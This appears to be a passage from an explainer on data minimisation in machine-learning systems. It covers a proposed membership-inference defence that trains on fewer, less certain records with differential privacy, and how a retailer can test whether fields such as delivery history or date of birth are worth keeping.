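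Collecting fewer facts about each person is usually safer than training on fewer people. Removing a field from the loan application, for example, protects every applicant. The defence that Ezzeddine and colleagues propose instead trains on a small selection of records, those the model is least certain about. People left out can't be exposed as members of the training set, but those who remain may be more exposed, because their records are often unusual and models tend to memorise more from small datasets. The defence therefore adds differential privacy.

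Some data is worth the risk of holding it. The retailer can't deliver a kettle without an address, and a lender that ignored payment history would make worse decisions. For less obvious cases, the retailer can remove a field, retrain the model and count the extra mistakes. If removing delivery history makes the fraud filter hold 40 more honest orders a month, the retailer has a case for keeping that history. If removing the date of birth changes nothing, the retailer should stop asking for it and delete the dates it already has.
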